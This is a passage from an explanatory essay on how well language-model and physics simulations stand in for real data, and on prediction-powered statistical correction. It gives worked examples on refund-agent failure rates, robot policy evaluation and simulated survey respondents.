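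GPT-4 did worse on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and reproduced 47% of them. Interactions matter for predicting whom a message will persuade. Hullman and colleagues also report that the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% in studies of sensitive topics such as race and gender. In other research they describe, the answers models gave as members of a social group were often closer to outsiders' ideas of the group than to members' own descriptions of themselves.

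### Why success may not carry over

A model may do well on published experiments because its training data described them. Suppose the training data described 60 of the 100 experiments in a test, and the model gets 95% of those right and 55% of the others. Its overall score is 79%, but a researcher who uses it for a new experiment should expect 55%. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people. Among those studies, only Hewitt and colleagues had checked predictions for new experiments. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several of their articles and found that it couldn't give them. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 hadn't learned the findings, because a model might have learned a finding without being able to give details of the article.

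Even if a simulation matches real observations in a fair test on one question, it may not match them on a slightly different one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers do not change as people's do when a small change in wording alters the meaning.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the test questions at random. For an economic game, they could list every combination of players and budgets that interests them, then have people play a random selection of those games. The model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorized some of the games. The estimate applies only to games on the list.

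High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because a model's small errors can differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. Suppose supporters of two equally large parties both give an average of $20 to charity, and a model predicts $22 for one party and $18 for the other. Its average error is zero and each prediction is off by only 10%, but the predictions show a $4 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. In an example that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labeled data with 90% accuracy, yet the 95% confidence intervals that researchers calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

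The researcher could rule out such errors only if she already knew how people answer the questions she plans to simulate, in which case she wouldn't need the simulation.

### Correcting the simulated average

Statistical correction avoids this difficulty by measuring the error in a random sample of the cases. It starts from a simple identity:

real average = simulated average + average of (real − simulated)

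However bad the simulator is, the real average equals the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated results. A developer can estimate the simulated average from many runs, and the average difference from a few cases for which she has both results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name and proved that it produces valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the machine-learning system that supplies the predictions.

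Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent mishandles refund requests. It simulates 10,000 requests, and the agent fails in 4% of them. The company also picks 200 requests at random, has the agent handle them for real, and simulates the same 200. The agent fails in 7% of the real cases and 5% of the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is:

4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%

The same sum can be written as 7% − (5% − 4%), which shows what the simulation contributes. In simulation, the agent failed on 5% of the 200 requests and 4% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly harder than average. Their real failure rate of 7% is therefore probably a little too high as an estimate of the overall rate, and the correction lowers it to 6%.

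How much to trust that adjustment depends on whether the simulator and reality fail in the same cases. Suppose the 200 requests divide up like this:

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Succeeds in reality | 4 | 182 | 186 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The difference between real and simulated results is 1 in eight cases, −1 in four, and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 12/200 − 0.02², or 0.0596. The variance of the simulated results is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. The standard error of the estimate is:

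√(0.0596 ÷ 200 + 0.0384 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0174

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.74 percentage points. The 200 real results alone would give √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 200), or 1.80 points, so the 10,200 simulated runs improved the estimate about as much as 16 more real cases would have. Simulating a million requests would barely help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs of real and simulated results.

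Now suppose the simulator reproduces ten of the 14 real failures and produces no false ones. The failure rates are still 7% and 5% and the estimate is still 6%, but the real and simulated results differ in only four pairs. The standard error falls to about 1.0 percentage point, and the simulation improves precision as much as roughly 440 extra real cases would.

### Good averages and useful pairs

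A simulator can have the right failure rate and still be useless for this purpose. Suppose the agent fails in 7% of both real and simulated requests, but failure in one is unrelated to failure in the other. The correction would then add the random variation of the simulated results to that of the real ones, raising the standard error from 1.80 to about 2.6 percentage points.

Statisticians prevent this by giving the simulation a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this method for combining automatic scores with a few human ratings. In the refund example, the estimate becomes 7% − λ × (5% − 4%), where λ is the weight. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. For the first set of pairs, the best weight is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of about 6.5% with a standard error of 1.59 points. With a well-chosen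 weight, the estimate should be at least as precise as one from the real data alone, although choosing the weight from a very small sample adds some error.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the most that a simulation can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results from case to case, then with unlimited simulated runs and the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its value with real data alone:

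1 − *ρ*²

A correlation of 0.5 between the simulated and real outcomes of a single policy's attempts can save at most 25% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.9 at most 81%. Robotics researchers usually report a different correlation, which compares the success rates of whole policies. A simulator can rank policies well even if it can't predict which of one policy's attempts will fail.

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) found a similar gap between ranking and correction. They trained 45 policies for each of two tasks, making a simulated cheetah run and a two-legged figure walk, and then ranked them with a learned world model. The model put about 98% of pairs in the right order for the cheetah and 90% for the walker. They then tried to correct the model's comparisons by starting two policies from the same state, hoping that its errors would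 be similar for both and cancel out.

The model's errors had almost no correlation between policies (0.007 and 0.09 on the two tasks), because the policies soon moved differently and the model made different mistakes about each. Ariq and Ahmad aimed to halve the number of real runs, but they saved none on the first task and about a quarter on the second. The "real" runs took place in a conventional physics simulator, so this work does not show how the correction would perform on a physical robot.

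### Savings on robots and surveys

Robotics researchers have tested the method on physical robots, with conventional or reconstructed simulations. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate. They had it pick up other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and compared its scores on 60 of them in reality and in a physics-based simulator. They then added up to 700 simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the correction reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. The theoretical maximum reduction at that correlation is about 52%, but the researchers used cautious intervals that remain valid for small samples.

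For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. This test included a starting position difficult both in reality and in simulation. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the correction saved nothing. The simulator had distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but had not predicted the smaller differences among the easy ones.

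*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller real sample. The researchers combined 20 paired trials of a robot trying to grasp an E-shaped block with 1,000 simulated trials. They repeated this with three different sets of 20 paired trials and compared the estimates with the success rate in 300 separate real trials.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 300 real trials | 65.0% | 60.3% |
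| Estimates from 20 real trials | 75%, 55%, 75% | 65%, 65%, 55% |
| Corrected estimates | 70%, 66%, 71% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for one policy and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other. The corrected estimates were also closer to the success rate in the 300 trials, missing it on average by 4 points instead of 10 for the first policy and by about 3 instead of 5 for the second. Three repeats are too few to measure a spread well. If the estimates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation behind the 2.6 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 16 points.

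Developers may have no pairs, for example if they collected their real data with an older policy. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network on real and simulated data from various sources to predict real results, then correct its predictions with a separate real sample. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%.

Gains from simulated people have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as using at most 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. Another project used 100 human answers to correct two simulated social surveys and gained up to 14%.

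For a simple average, a gain of 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between predicted and actual answers. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found, because they compared average effects across experiments, and averages are much easier to predict than individuals' answers. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how accurate any model could be. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several versions of the correction and provides software to help researchers divide a budget between human data and predictions.

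### Where the real cases must come from

The correction works with any simulator, but the paired cases must be a random sample from the population the developer wants to know about, and the simulated cases must represent the same population. If the refund company let its agent handle only simple real requests, it would measure the simulator's error only on simple requests. The estimate could be badly wrong for complicated ones, and its confidence interval would not account for that error.

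Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. They had no collection of thousands of real objects with matching computer models, so they took most of their simulated objects from public libraries. They removed any that were unlike the real objects, but the remaining simulated objects might still have differed from the real ones in ways that affected the result.

A developer can adjust for a known imbalance. If complicated requests make up 10% of the real population but only 5% of the paired sample, she can count each of them about twice as heavily. This doesn't help with a kind of request that the sample leaves out completely.

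For the same reason, statistical correction can't guarantee a forecast for a system that nobody has used yet. The hospital company's simulator overstated policy A's failure rate by 10 percentage points and policy B's by 13. If the company measured the error with A and subtracted it from B's simulated rate of 17%, it would get 7%, although B really fails on 4% of trips. The corrected rate for A would be 6%, so the company would still choose A, the worse policy. To use this correction, the company would have to assume that the simulator's error is the same for both policies, and indirect tests always require this kind of judgment.

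Simulations of unprecedented conditions are even harder to correct, because there are no real outcomes to pair with the simulated ones. No sample of today's weather can correct a climate model's error for a much warmer world unless scientists have a separate reason to think the error is the same in both climates.

A company can correct a large simulation of a new AI system by releasing the system to a small random share of users and simulating those users' cases too. The corrected estimate then applies to all the company's users, as long as they and the system don't change. The estimate comes too late to prevent harm in the first cases, but it can help the company decide whether to release the system more widely.

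The paired cases also have to be new to the simulator. If the company trained its simulator on the 200 refund requests, the simulator would match those requests unusually well, and the correction would be too small. Luo and colleagues avoid this in *X4Val* by using some real cases for training and different ones for the correction.

Measuring rare failures takes more real cases than most developers can collect. If the agent failed in none of the 200 requests, either in reality or in simulation, every difference would be zero. The standard formula would then give the correction a margin of error of zero, although the real failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Methods designed for small samples avoid this false precision, but their intervals may be too wide to be useful.

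Hullman and colleagues also object that a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the bias reliably may be able to answer her question with those alone. A gain of 13% may not justify the extra work for an ordinary survey, but it could for an expensive medical trial.

### Simulation as a way to choose what to test

Researchers who use a simulation only to find ideas to test don't need to correct it. Suppose a health agency has 200 possible messages to encourage vaccination, ten of which would work, and can test only 20 with people. If it chose 20 at random, it would expect to include one that works. If a language model ranked all 200 and its top 20 included five that work, the agency would be testing five times as many good messages. The model's ranking could be biased and poorly calibrated and still be useful, because the agency would choose which messages to use based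 on the test with people. The main drawback is that the agency would never test the other five good messages.

For this purpose, the model only has to choose better than the agency would on its own. That is a much easier standard to meet, and the megastudies suggest that GPT-4 can do about as well as experts. Bickley notes that combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone. Engineers use the same strategy when they search a simulation for dangerous robot behavior and then stage the same scene with a real robot.

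Small effects are a problem because a slight bias in the model can be larger than the effect. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so a simulated pilot study could produce many false leads.

The agency also shouldn't use the predicted effect sizes to plan its experiment. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the model predicts every effect to be twice its real size, an agency that trusted it would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed, and might then abandon a message that works.

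Testing only the top-ranked messages on people doesn't show how many good messages the model ranked too low. The agency could find out by also testing some randomly chosen low-ranked messages in each project. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely report both the human results and how they used simulations to choose their studies, so that researchers can learn how reliable such rankings are in each field.
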